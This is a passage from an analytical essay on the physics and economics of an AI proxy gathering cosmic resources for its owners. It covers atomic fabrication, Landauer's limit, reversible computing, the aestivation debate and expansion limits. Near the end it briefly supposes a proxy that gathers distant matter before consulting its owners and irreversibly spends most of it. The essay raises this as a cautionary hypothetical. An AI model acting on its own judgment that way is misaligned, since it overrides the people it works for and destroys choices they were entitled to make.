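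The microscope already allows a crude form of this, since the team can look at the site after each step. Blue and colleagues once found that a removal had left an extra silicon atom on the surface, and they took it away with another tool. But some mistakes will be hard to undo. If 7 per cent of steps fail and the builder can fix 99 per cent of the failures, about one step in 1,400 leaves lasting damage. A 100-step product would still come out perfect 93 per cent of the time, a 1,000-step product half the time, and a 10,000-step product about once in 1,100 tries.

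For larger things, builders would need more than one layer of protection. They could make small blocks, test them and throw away the bad ones before joining the rest, so that a misplaced atom would ruin only one block. They could also design products that work in spite of some defects, as living things do. These protections matter more if the machines replicate, because badly made copies would go on to build worse ones. Von Neumann's tape helps by giving each machine a description to build from. If every machine uses a checked copy of the original description instead of imitating its parent, faults in one machine's body need not pass to the next.

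Large-scale production would also have to run at higher temperatures. If each placement, with the preparation it needs, gave off 5 eV of heat, placing a kilogram of carbon would release about 20 MJ. Pumping that heat from 4.4 K up to room temperature would take at least 67 joules of work for each joule removed, or about 1,300 MJ. At 77 K the minimum is about 58 MJ, so the silicon results at that temperature are more encouraging than the same perfect score at 4 K.

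### Other routes to general-purpose fabrication

The CBN experiments depend on people choosing sites and tools. Computers can take over some of this work, though the advances described here are in automation rather than speed. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Baddorf, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) trained a system by trial and error to find carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface and move them with a microscope tip. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at the laboratory that builds custom materials by moving individual molecules. Adrien's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (2026) reports that one run lasted more than 25 hours and produced a structure with electronic properties that the researchers had chosen in advance.

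Other methods are less precise but can build larger objects or work inside a solid. Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) reports that researchers used electron beams to move columns of atoms inside a solid crystal, where a surface tool can't reach. Popa's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (2026) reports that the start-up Atomic Machines has raised $250 million for a system that builds micrometre-scale machines directly from computer code. Even a cube of silicon one micrometre wide contains about 50 billion atoms.

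Governments have paid for some of this research. Canada's Strategic Innovation Fund supports CBN's work. The Department of Energy's *A Radical Tool for 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting* describes a two-year American project, begun in 2018 at the University of California, Los Angeles, that planned to shape a microscope tip by pulling atoms off it with reactive molecules fixed to a surface. CBN's inverted microscope uses the same basic arrangement. The Nanofactory Collaboration's long-term aim was a desktop factory that would build diamond-like products. It refers to a first full description of one possible route to such a factory, published in 2025, but a working factory is still a long way off.

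Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying a different approach. In its £50 million *Universal Fabricators* programme, 11 teams aim to design proteins that guide other materials into place. The target products are hollow optical fibres, membranes with precisely sized pores, and strong magnets without rare-earth elements, none of which industry can yet mass-produce. The main obstacle is that researchers can design a single protein but can't yet direct trillions of them to assemble into something large enough to hold.

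### Many things or anything

In *Universal Fabricator*, an early draft of ARIA's plan, Jayapurna aims for a "practically universal" range of products, meaning materials for almost any function, without needing a "technically universal" range of atomic arrangements. Owners who want to turn mirrors into dwellings need only the practical kind, because ordinary factories can make beams, windows and airtight walls without positioning each atom. Atomic precision would matter more for computers, medicines and very strong materials.

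A technically universal machine is probably impossible. To build something atom by atom, a machine needs a sequence of steps in which every half-finished stage holds together long enough for the next step. Some structures have no such sequence, much like the patterns in Moore's proof. A tool can't reach inside a closed cage to add a missing atom, for example, although it could put the atom there before closing the cage. And some materials exist only under enormous pressure, so they would fly apart as the machine built them.

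Even a machine that could build a given structure would need a description of it. A perfect diamond needs only a short description, because the same pattern repeats throughout. An arbitrary arrangement of atoms can't be compressed this way, and at even one bit per atom, the plan for a kilogram of carbon would take 5 × 10²⁵ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. Machines could therefore make new rock from an asteroid's elements, but to recreate the original they would need an atom-by-atom record that nobody is likely to have.

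Designers also need to know how to get the function they want. CBN calculates that the two bonds that compete when the tool pulls away differ in strength by only about 1 per cent, with the wrong one slightly weaker, yet in experiments the right one nearly always broke. Better computers and AI should make such predictions more reliable. Until they do, a stock of perfectly sorted elements may be useless for some purposes only because nobody has a design, which delays their use but loses no material.

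Feedstock also limits what a machine can build. A machine that places carbon can't produce gold, and it needs its carbon in a form its tools can carry. CBN's carbon-placing tool weighs about 20 times as much as the two carbon atoms it delivers. If nobody could refill the tools, making a kilogram of carbon product would use up about 20 kg of them, including 3 kg of germanium and 5 kg of iodine. Anyone building this way would need to recover the spent tools or find versions made from common elements.

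Energy is a much smaller concern for anyone with a Dyson swarm. At Drexler's 4 MJ per kilogram, rebuilding the entire mass of the Mercury swarm would take about an hour and a half of its output. If the real figure were a hundred times higher, it would take about six days. The AI proxy's choice of what to keep could matter more. If the proxy scrapped its general-purpose factories after using them to make collectors, the owners would have plenty of metal and power but few ways to use them. The proxy could instead keep at least one factory that can copy itself, a library of designs, and a small stock of every element the factory needs. Together these would take up very little of the total mass.

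## Energy already spent and the thermodynamic cost of reversal

Owners can melt down a factory that their AI proxy built, but they cannot recover the energy used to build it. That energy still exists, but most of it has left the factory as infrared light, and once the light is leaving the solar system, nothing the owners send can catch it.

Waste heat can still do useful work while it is hotter than its surroundings. A full Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would radiate at about 630 K, while space is at 2.7 K. If the proxy put a second layer of radiators further out and kept them at 60 K, engines working between the two layers could turn up to 90 per cent of the heat into useful work. But radiating the Sun's whole output at 60 K would require an outer layer with about 12,000 times the area of the inner one. The proxy therefore has to put a lot of material into radiators or let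 a lot of free energy escape.

### What gathering stores and what it spends

Some of the energy a proxy uses stays in the stock. A kilogram of rock lifted off Mercury has at least 9 MJ more energy than it had on the surface, and if it fell back, a magnetic brake could in principle recover nearly all of that energy. Refined metal also stores energy. Smelters use about 50 MJ of electricity to make a kilogram of aluminium, which would release about 29 MJ if it recombined with oxygen.

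| What the proxy does | Energy left in the stock | Energy lost as heat or exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts a kilogram off Mercury | 9 MJ, as height | Losses in the launcher and its power supply |
| Smelts a kilogram of aluminium | 29 MJ, as chemical energy | About 21 MJ |
| Builds a kilogram of product with Drexler's machines | Depends on the product | About 4 MJ |
| Stops a probe at its destination | None | All the energy of the fuel |
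| Runs a one-gigawatt data centre for a year | Almost none | 3 × 10¹⁶ J |

Computing stores the least energy. The data centre's results may be very valuable to its owners, but they are not a source of energy. Even an exabyte (8 × 10¹⁸ bits) of blank memory could supply at most about 0.02 joules of work at room temperature. Proxies are AI systems and may spend much of their energy on computing, so it matters how much of the resulting heat they could avoid.

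### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Landauer's principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics in a few steps. Suppose a memory holds one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and somebody resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The entropy of a system with *W* equally likely arrangements is *k* ln *W*. Resetting the bit reduces *W* from two to one, so the memory's entropy falls by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least *k* ln 2. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*, which gives

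*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

The memory has the same energy before and after, so whoever resets it has to supply this energy as work.

| Temperature | Where | Least heat per bit | Most bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 K | Radiators of a full swarm at Mercury's distance | 6.0 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 300 K | A warm room | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 60 K | The outer radiators described above | 5.7 × 10⁻²² J | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
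| 2.7 K | Space today | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.9 × 10²² |

A computer in space can approach the last figure but not reach it, because it has to be warmer than its surroundings to radiate heat into them.

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Anders Sandberg explains that a computer with plenty of blank memory could clear an unwanted bit without using energy, by swapping it for one it knows to be 0. This only moves the uncertainty, though, and the blank memory eventually runs out. Blank memory is therefore a store of negentropy, and each blank bit can absorb one unwanted bit at any temperature.

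### How close real machines come

Physicists first confirmed the principle in 2012, using a microscopic particle held by laser light. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) measured how the work needed to erase a bit depends on the speed of erasure. Their memory was a tiny cantilever, a flexible strip fixed at one end, which naturally vibrates about 1,090 times a second. Electric forces gave it two resting positions, representing 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the team merged the two positions, moved the cantilever to the chosen side, and restored the second position.

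When they took about a hundred times as long as the cantilever needs to settle, which is roughly 2 milliseconds, the work matched Landauer's minimum to within 1 per cent. For somewhat faster erasures, lasting a time *τ*, it followed

*W* = *kT*(ln 2 + *B*/*τ*),

where *B* was about 3.9 milliseconds. An erasure lasting ten vibrations, or 9 milliseconds, therefore takes about 60 per cent more than the minimum.

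If the erasure takes less time than the cantilever needs to settle, heat can't escape in time. The process then resembles squeezing gas in an insulated cylinder. Halving the space doubles the temperature, so the erasure takes at least *kT* of work instead of 0.69 *kT*. The team used machine learning to look for efficient ways to erase quickly. For an erasure lasting one vibration, the resulting method took a quarter of the work of the simple method and rarely failed.

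These times are specific to the cantilever. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes a calculation for an idealised quantum bit closely connected to its surroundings. Erasing the bit releases about 2.6*ħ*/*τ* more heat than the minimum, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *τ* is the erasure time. For an erasure lasting a nanosecond, the extra heat would be only about 0.01 per cent of the minimum at room temperature, but about 1 per cent at 2.7 K, where the minimum is smaller. A mature civilisation might therefore erase bits quickly with little waste, although cold computers would have to run more slowly to get as close to their minimum.

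Ordinary memory can't reach the minimum energy for erasure at any speed. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) counted single electrons moving in and out of a silicon memory cell at 300 K. This kind of cell, the main type in computers, stores a bit as electric charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. The capacitor has only one resting charge, so the transistor has to hold the charge away from that value. Erasing starts by switching the transistor on, which lets the charge move toward its resting value. The energy this releases turns into heat however slowly the charge flows.

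In the run the team describes in most detail, their formula gives about 4.3 *kT* of heat, six times the minimum, with an error rate of around 0.2 per cent. Making errors rarer requires a bigger difference in charge, which releases more heat. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same problem in most modern electronics, since nearly all of it consists of transistors and capacitors.

The chips that run AI are much further from the limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that each switch of a modern logic gate releases 1,000 to a million times Landauer's minimum energy. It uses a figure of about 1.8 joules for each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model produces, enough to erase 6 × 10²⁰ bits at Landauer's minimum.

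According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the energy needed for one computing operation has fallen from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a trillionth of a joule. The paper projects that standard chips will stop improving at roughly a tenth of that. This is still tens of millions of times the minimum needed to erase one bit, although an operation involves many bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the human brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as current AI hardware, so better hardware is possible. But efficient chips do not guarantee that a proxy will use less energy, since people have so far responded to cheaper AI by using more of it.

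### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid much of this heat by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate takes three bits and swaps the second and third depending on the value of the first, so applying it twice restores the original bits.

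Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist who discovered the principle, thought that a computer that never deleted anything would soon fill up with records. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts how his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards to undo every intermediate step, so only the answer uses up blank memory. This takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation, but Bennett later found ways to trade memory against time.

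Reversible logic saves little energy on its own, because ordinary circuits also waste energy when they change voltage. If an engineer connects an empty capacitor straight to a battery, half of the energy that leaves the battery turns into heat, whatever the resistance of the wires. Raising the voltage gradually over a time *t* reduces the heat to about

*Q* = (*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²,

where *R* is the resistance, *C* the capacitance and *V* the final voltage, provided that *t* is much longer than *RC*. Taking ten times as long therefore releases a tenth as much heat. Engineers call this adiabatic charging. It suits reversible logic because the circuit has kept track of what each capacitor holds, and can later lower the voltage gradually from the right starting point.

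Hannah Earley, who calculated how heat relates to speed in reversible computers in 2022 and co-founded the chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed halves the energy per operation. The chip also performs half as many operations a second, so its power falls to a quarter, and two such chips do the work of the original on half the power. A proxy with plenty of material and no deadline could cut power much further by running a huge number of slow processors.

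Results from hardware are still modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's Ice River chip, tested in August 2025, used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. It combines reversible logic with a built-in power supply that sends energy back and forth like a pendulum. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, Earley said the team had kept the logic on its first chip simple and unoptimised, so the design can presumably be improved.

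Two recent design studies find larger savings. *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) presents adiabatic gates designed for a commercial 16-nanometre process. The best used 3.83 times less energy than standard gates, and an adding circuit used up to 5.3 times less. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a circuit that would recycle about 29/30 of its energy each clock cycle.

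Such figures are hard to compare because, as *RENESIS* (2026) points out, slowing an adiabatic circuit down makes it look better. Even a thirtyfold saving would leave most chips well above Landauer's minimum for each switch. The work so far shows that engineers can recover some of the energy, but it does not show how close a large, reliable computer could get to using none.

Errors will prevent a reversible computer from running without using any energy. A cosmic ray or a random movement of atoms can flip a bit, and the computer has no record that would let it reverse the change. It can find the error using spare bits that check the others, but it then has to erase the information about what went wrong, which uses energy. Sandberg expects error correction to be the largest use of energy in the long run, even if everything else is reversible.

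Errors also mean that slower is not always better. If friction creates entropy *a*/*t* in an operation lasting a time *t*, and errors build up at a steady rate *b*, the total per operation is

*s* = *a*/*t* + *bt*.

The entropy created per operation is lowest when *t* = √(*a*/*b*), where the two terms are equal. A computer running at half or twice this speed creates 25 per cent more entropy per operation, and one running at ten times this speed creates about five times as much.

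### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) therefore suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilisations might gather resources and then aestivate, or sleep through a warm season. This could explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

As the universe expands, the radiation left over from the Big Bang cools. In about 1.4 trillion years it will be colder than a faint radiation that the expansion produces, which stays at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can at 2.7 K. At that rate, converting the Earth's entire mass into energy would allow more computation than burning everything in the observable universe would today.

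Sandberg and colleagues expected the real gain to be much smaller. At such low temperatures, heat radiates so slowly that even a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. They considered a temperature of 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, which the background will reach in about 270 billion years. The gain would then be a factor of roughly 270 million.

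Charles Bennett disputed the argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), written with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. The paper uses a simple model to find where the argument went wrong. In the model, a civilisation's computers produce errors, which collect on a memory tape. A machine erases the tape using energy from a finite reservoir, such as a battery. It can release heat into an infinite bath, which represents the background radiation and cools on a fixed schedule.

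In the first version of the model, the reservoir can supply work but can't absorb entropy. All the entropy from the tape must go into the bath, so a reservoir with energy *E* can erase at most *E*/(*kT* ln 2) bits, where *T* is the temperature of the bath. Halving *T* doubles the number of bits, so the civilisation should wait for the bath to cool.

But real reservoirs can absorb entropy. Take two kilograms of water, one at 350 K and the other at 290 K. An engine running on the difference could power the erasing machine and put the tape's entropy into the cooler water, until both were at 320 K. This could erase about 4 × 10²⁴ bits without using the bath at all. If somebody simply mixed the water, it would also end up at 320 K, but without erasing anything. In general, a reservoir with entropy *S* can absorb

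*N* = (*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*)/(*k* ln 2)

bits, where *S*ₘₐₓ is the most entropy it could have with the same energy. The temperature of the bath does not appear in the formula, so waiting for it to fall does not help. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whenever the civilisation chooses to use it. Hanson's summary, in Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, is that people can use the negentropy they already have "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

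Waiting begins to pay once the whole reservoir has settled to one temperature, *T*ᵣ, and the only remaining difference is between it and the bath. If the reservoir has a constant heat capacity *C*, it can then erase

*N* = (*C*/(*k* ln 2)) × (*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*))

bits. A reservoir at 300 K could erase about ten times as many bits with a bath at 0.27 K as with one at 2.7 K. A civilisation that used the difference immediately would cool its reservoir to the temperature of the bath and gain almost nothing from later cooling. Each small fall in temperature, Δ*T*, would allow a number of erasures proportional to (Δ*T*)², and the number of such falls is proportional only to 1/Δ*T*, so the total shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller.

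Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait while it can still gain control of more matter or use internal differences in the matter it has. Even when it can do neither, it could put off waiting by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated container and using it as another reservoir.

The critics seem to be right about the thermodynamics. The original argument treated all of a reservoir's energy as free energy and overlooked the reservoir's ability to absorb entropy. It also assumed that cooling a computer always wastes energy, but an ideal refrigerator can run backwards and recover the energy it used.

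A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that no container is perfect, so entropy put into a reservoir would eventually leak into the background. This would reduce the later gain, but leaks would also reduce the energy that a civilisation was saving. The model leaves out limits on insulation and the finite size of atoms, so it does not show how well either plan would work over trillions of years.

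Another commenter asked whether a civilisation could use a very large black hole as a heat sink, an idea Sandberg and colleagues had also considered. If Hawking's theory is right, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has a temperature of about 10⁻¹⁴ K, far below that of space today. A civilisation that could send its waste heat there might not need to wait for the rest of the universe to cool.

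The dispute matters less to a proxy's owners than the factor of 10³⁰ suggests. If a proxy burns 1 per cent of its hydrogen before handing over the rest, the owners can still do about 99 per cent of what they could have done with all of it, whichever side is right. The dispute affects only how much the missing 1 per cent would have been worth later. If the original argument were sound, almost any early use of stored energy would be worth far less than saving it. On Bennett and colleagues' account, an early use is justified if it is worth more than a later use of the same negentropy.

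Owners who have not chosen a goal still have good reason to save negentropy, because what the proxy uses cannot be recovered at any temperature. The proxy should therefore use as little as it can and prevent hot and cold parts of the stock from reaching the same temperature on their own. Better hardware is another reason to wait, and it could arrive much sooner than a colder universe. If chips could get even a thousand times closer to Landauer's minimum, fuel saved until then would do a thousand times as much computing.

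### Repurposing and reversal

A reversible computer can return to its exact starting state because it keeps the information needed to retrace every step. Owners who want to reverse what a proxy did to ordinary matter likewise need a record of its earlier state, as well as free energy. Repurposing the matter also takes free energy, but it requires a design for the new product rather than a record of the earlier state.

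A half-kilogram book releases about 8 MJ when it burns. Its owners can print it again if someone has a copy of the text. Without a copy, they do not know which letters to print, even if they have plenty of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen and all the energy they want. Energy is not what stops them, since a million characters take up about 8 million bits, and erasing that much memory at room temperature takes at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J.

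According to the known laws of physics, the smoke, ash and light from a burned text together still determine what it said. Recovering it would mean tracing the path of every molecule and every particle of light, including the light that has escaped into space. Quanta Magazine gives the similar example of milk stirred into coffee, which someone could separate only by knowing the path of each drop.

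The copy restores the text but not the creases, pencil notes or arrangement of the fibres. How much a proxy can reverse therefore depends on how much it recorded first. Scanning the surface of an asteroid one kilometre across at a resolution of one millimetre would produce about three trillion points, or some 10 terabytes at 24 bits each. That would be enough to build a good replica of the surface and would use a negligible share of the proxy's resources. It would not preserve the asteroid's interior or the atomic detail that a future scientist might want.

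### How much of the stock a proxy would spend

Energy lost during accumulation would be a small part of what a star holds. In a year, the Sun emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ J, and fusing all its hydrogen into helium would release about 9 × 10⁴⁴ J. A proxy that used the Sun's full output for a year would therefore spend

(1.2 × 10³⁴)/(9 × 10⁴⁴) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹

of this fusion energy, or roughly one part in 10¹¹.

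The share is even smaller for owners who can use black holes to release energy from matter that has finished fusing. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun turns 1.35 × 10²⁷ kg of its mass into light over ten billion years, less than 0.07 per cent of the total. That averages 1.35 × 10¹⁷ kg a year, or about 7 parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's mass.

Even these figures overstate the proxy's effect, because sunlight that nobody collects is lost anyway. The owners lose only what the proxy could have stored instead. That could be a lot if the proxy would otherwise have used the sunlight to lift hydrogen out of the Sun, but the owners would still have billions of years to do that.

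The loss can be much larger when the proxy draws on a small stock that nothing refills. Fusing all the deuterium in the Earth's oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun emits in half a day. That energy would last humanity more than 20 billion years at its present rate of use, but a proxy consuming it at a thousandth of the Sun's output would use it up in less than a year and a half. It would be better to run large projects on sunlight and save the deuterium for places and times without sunlight.

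In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a fusion-powered space probe uses up more than 99.8 per cent of its starting mass by the time it stops. Its owners can't use that fuel for anything else, although the payload may gather far more material than the journey consumed.

A proxy that tried to bring distant matter home could spend most of a far larger stock. The best possible rocket turns part of its mass into light and sends the light out behind it. If it has to reach a speed *v*, the fraction of its mass that remains is

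√((1 − *v*/*c*)/(1 + *v*/*c*)),

where *c* is the speed of light. At half the speed of light this is 58 per cent, and at nine-tenths it is 23 per cent, without allowing for slowing down at the end. Matter in distant galaxies has to move fast to overcome the expansion of the universe. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that if machines were already in place everywhere within reach, they could bring home 35 per cent of the mass. Allowing for the time the machines need to get there, even at the speed of light, reduces this to 7.7 per cent.

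The result could still be more than 2,000 times the mass of the home supercluster, all in one region. That might be a good trade for owners who want a single connected civilisation, but a very bad one for owners who are content to use the matter where it is. A proxy that gathers the matter before asking them will have used up more than nine-tenths of it for a goal they may not have.

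## Time lost to reconversion and to distance

Even if the owners could convert a stock of matter or energy without waste, they would have to wait before using it. Somebody has to invent the machinery, the machinery has to process the stock, and instructions have to reach any part of it that is in other galaxies.

### Waiting for better technology

Until technology matures, an AI proxy has to gather resources in the forms that present industry uses, such as chips, power stations and factories. Turning a chip factory into a hospital today would mean scrapping most of it. A single owner can sell the factory and buy a hospital, but the factory still makes chips, so trade would not help if everyone wanted hospitals at once.

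The length of this period depends partly on how much AI speeds up research. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay on the EA Forum, reports a conservative estimate by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Under this estimate, research capability would grow about fivefold a year, and so about ten million-fold in a decade, enough for more than three hundred years of technological progress at present rates. Progress would speed up far less than capability would grow, presumably because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. For comparison, a research workforce growing by 5 per cent a year would take about 330 years to become ten million times larger.

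Three hundred years is roughly the time from the first practical steam engines to now. But nobody knows whether maturity is three hundred or three thousand years away at present rates, so the estimate does not give a date for it.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very fast once it automated AI research. But it says the weak point in confident forecasts like Cotra's is that hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be for such AI to develop particular technologies.

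Epoch AI wants more people to try such calculations, and gives examples of early ones that turned out well. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. These cases support the method, but they also show how much work can remain after someone gets the physics right. Drexler published *Nanosystems* more than thirty years ago, and the best laboratories still place carbon two atoms at a time.

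AI could shorten such gaps by choosing better experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results. It could run thousands of microscopes instead of one, once somebody had built them. Engineers can't watch a spacecraft part for a million years to see whether it lasts, so they rely on shorter, harsher tests. The philosopher Toby Ord sees obstacles even in AI research, where most of the work happens on computers. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that he doubts self-improving AI will cause an intelligence explosion, because coding may not be the bottleneck. Research also requires deciding which experiments to run and noticing the important conceptual problems. That objection weakens as AI gets better at these tasks, but physical tests still take just as long.

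Construction is easier to estimate. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything and could manufacture its own workers. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. When construction time is included, doubling still takes under two years.

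The first doublings would be slower, because there are few robots now and few machines for making them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series, thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be difficult with current technology, but that this probably wouldn't prevent fast growth. Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect the growth rate, but this calculation does not address how quickly anyone can build chip factories.

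This kind of growth might make the waiting period less wasteful. Binder notes that the same machines, materials and robots could make homes as easily as factories. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's interview with Binder, adds that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. If most of a proxy's equipment lasts only a few years, owners who settle on a goal can replace it with something else as it wears out. They lose much more on things that last, such as dams and tunnels.

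### How long a conversion takes

Once the right machinery exists, the conversion time depends mainly on how fast the machinery can copy itself. Suppose the owners inherit a Dyson swarm of mass *M* and want to turn it into dwellings. The proxy has kept some general-purpose factories with a total mass *m*, a billionth of the swarm's. A factory can make its own mass of anything, including factories, in a time *d*. If the owners let the factories double *N* times and then switch them all to making dwellings, the job takes

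*t* = *d* × (*N* + *M*/(2ᴺ*m*) − 1).

After 20 doublings, the factories make up a thousandth of the stock, and converting the rest takes about 950 more doubling times. After 27 doublings, they make up 13 per cent, and converting the rest takes only six and a half more doubling times, or about 33 in total. Two further doublings would save less than four doubling times and leave more than half of the stock as factories, which the owners would then have to convert as well.

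| Time for a factory to copy itself | Basis | Time to convert the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Drexler's estimate for molecular manufacturing | 4 days |
| 2 weeks | Solar power equipment built by robots, which Binder thinks could double in weeks | 15 months |
| 1 year | Binder's estimate for 2017 methods | 33 years |
| 500 years | A self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 | 17,000 years |

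Armstrong and Sandberg describe Freitas's assumptions as extraordinarily conservative. Gathering fuel takes most of the 500 years. People who had spent centuries agreeing on a goal might not mind another 33 years, but surely would mind 17,000.

As with the dismantling of Mercury, the starting mass matters much less. Factories a thousand times smaller would need only ten more doublings.

Other limits would probably prevent a four-day conversion. Finishing in four days would require more power than the whole swarm supplies if each kilogram took more than about 60 MJ to convert. The factories would also have to reach the material, and one travelling at 10 km/s would take more than two months to cover the distance between Mercury's orbit and the Sun. A proxy could avoid some of this delay by keeping small factories all around the swarm.

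Solar equipment also cannot multiply faster than it supplies the energy used to make it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this limit to find the fastest growth possible with solar panels on Earth. Near Mercury, where sunlight is much stronger, the limit allows very fast growth. If the half-millimetre collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan took 50 MJ per kilogram to make, about as much as smelting aluminium, each would supply that energy in about 18 hours. Their plan allows five years for processing the material and placing it in orbit, so better machinery could speed it up a great deal before energy became the limit.

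### How expansion limits what anyone can reach

Beyond the solar system, distance adds a delay that no machinery can remove. Gravity holds the Milky Way and about 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group, but the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains how this affects a civilisation that wants to spread.

Let *a*(*t*) be the size of the gaps between groups at time *t*, relative to their size today. Light always travels one light-year in a year, but once the gaps have doubled, that covers only half as much of today's map. The furthest galaxy that light leaving now could ever reach is therefore at a present distance of

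*D* = *c* ∫ d*t*/*a*(*t*),

adding up every moment from now to the infinite future. The total is finite, because the gaps will eventually double every 12 billion years, and each such period then adds half as much distance as the one before. Ord puts *D* at 16.5 billion light-years. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the same boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (light from there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength). Most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's famous deep images are already beyond it.

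Spacecraft reach less than light does. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes could get if they accelerated once and then coasted.

| Launch speed | Furthest reach, in today's distances | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light-years | 1.16 × 10⁸ |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light-years | 7.62 × 10⁸ |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 × 10⁹ |

Doubling the speed multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by about 36, mainly because volume grows with the cube of distance. A coasting probe also slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, because the expansion of the universe reduces its momentum. Ord points out that a probe could stop along the way and accelerate again. If it averaged half the speed of light, it would get twice as far as the coasting probe and could reach about eight times as many galaxies.

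The boundary moves closer every year. The gaps are at their present size now, by definition, so a launch delayed by one year loses one light-year of reach. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost is

3 × 1/(16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 5.5 billion. This agrees with Ord's rounded figure of one part in 5 billion. With about 20 billion galaxies in range, three or so slip out of reach each year. Ord also estimates the share lost after longer delays, which is nearly the same at any speed above 2 per cent of light speed. The middle column applies that share to the 20 billion galaxies within reach of light.

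| Delay before leaving | Number lost, out of 20 billion | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 4 million | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 40 million | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 400 million | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 4 billion | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 16 billion | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the Local Group | Nearly 100% |

These figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model, and that the limits might not apply if a replacement model had no acceleration. The civilisation probably could not change the expansion. Sandberg and colleagues point out that any change would start in one place and spread no faster than light.

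### Why waiting may cost little

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates the absolute losses from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. If advanced computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay therefore means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or some 10²⁹ for every second. With only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

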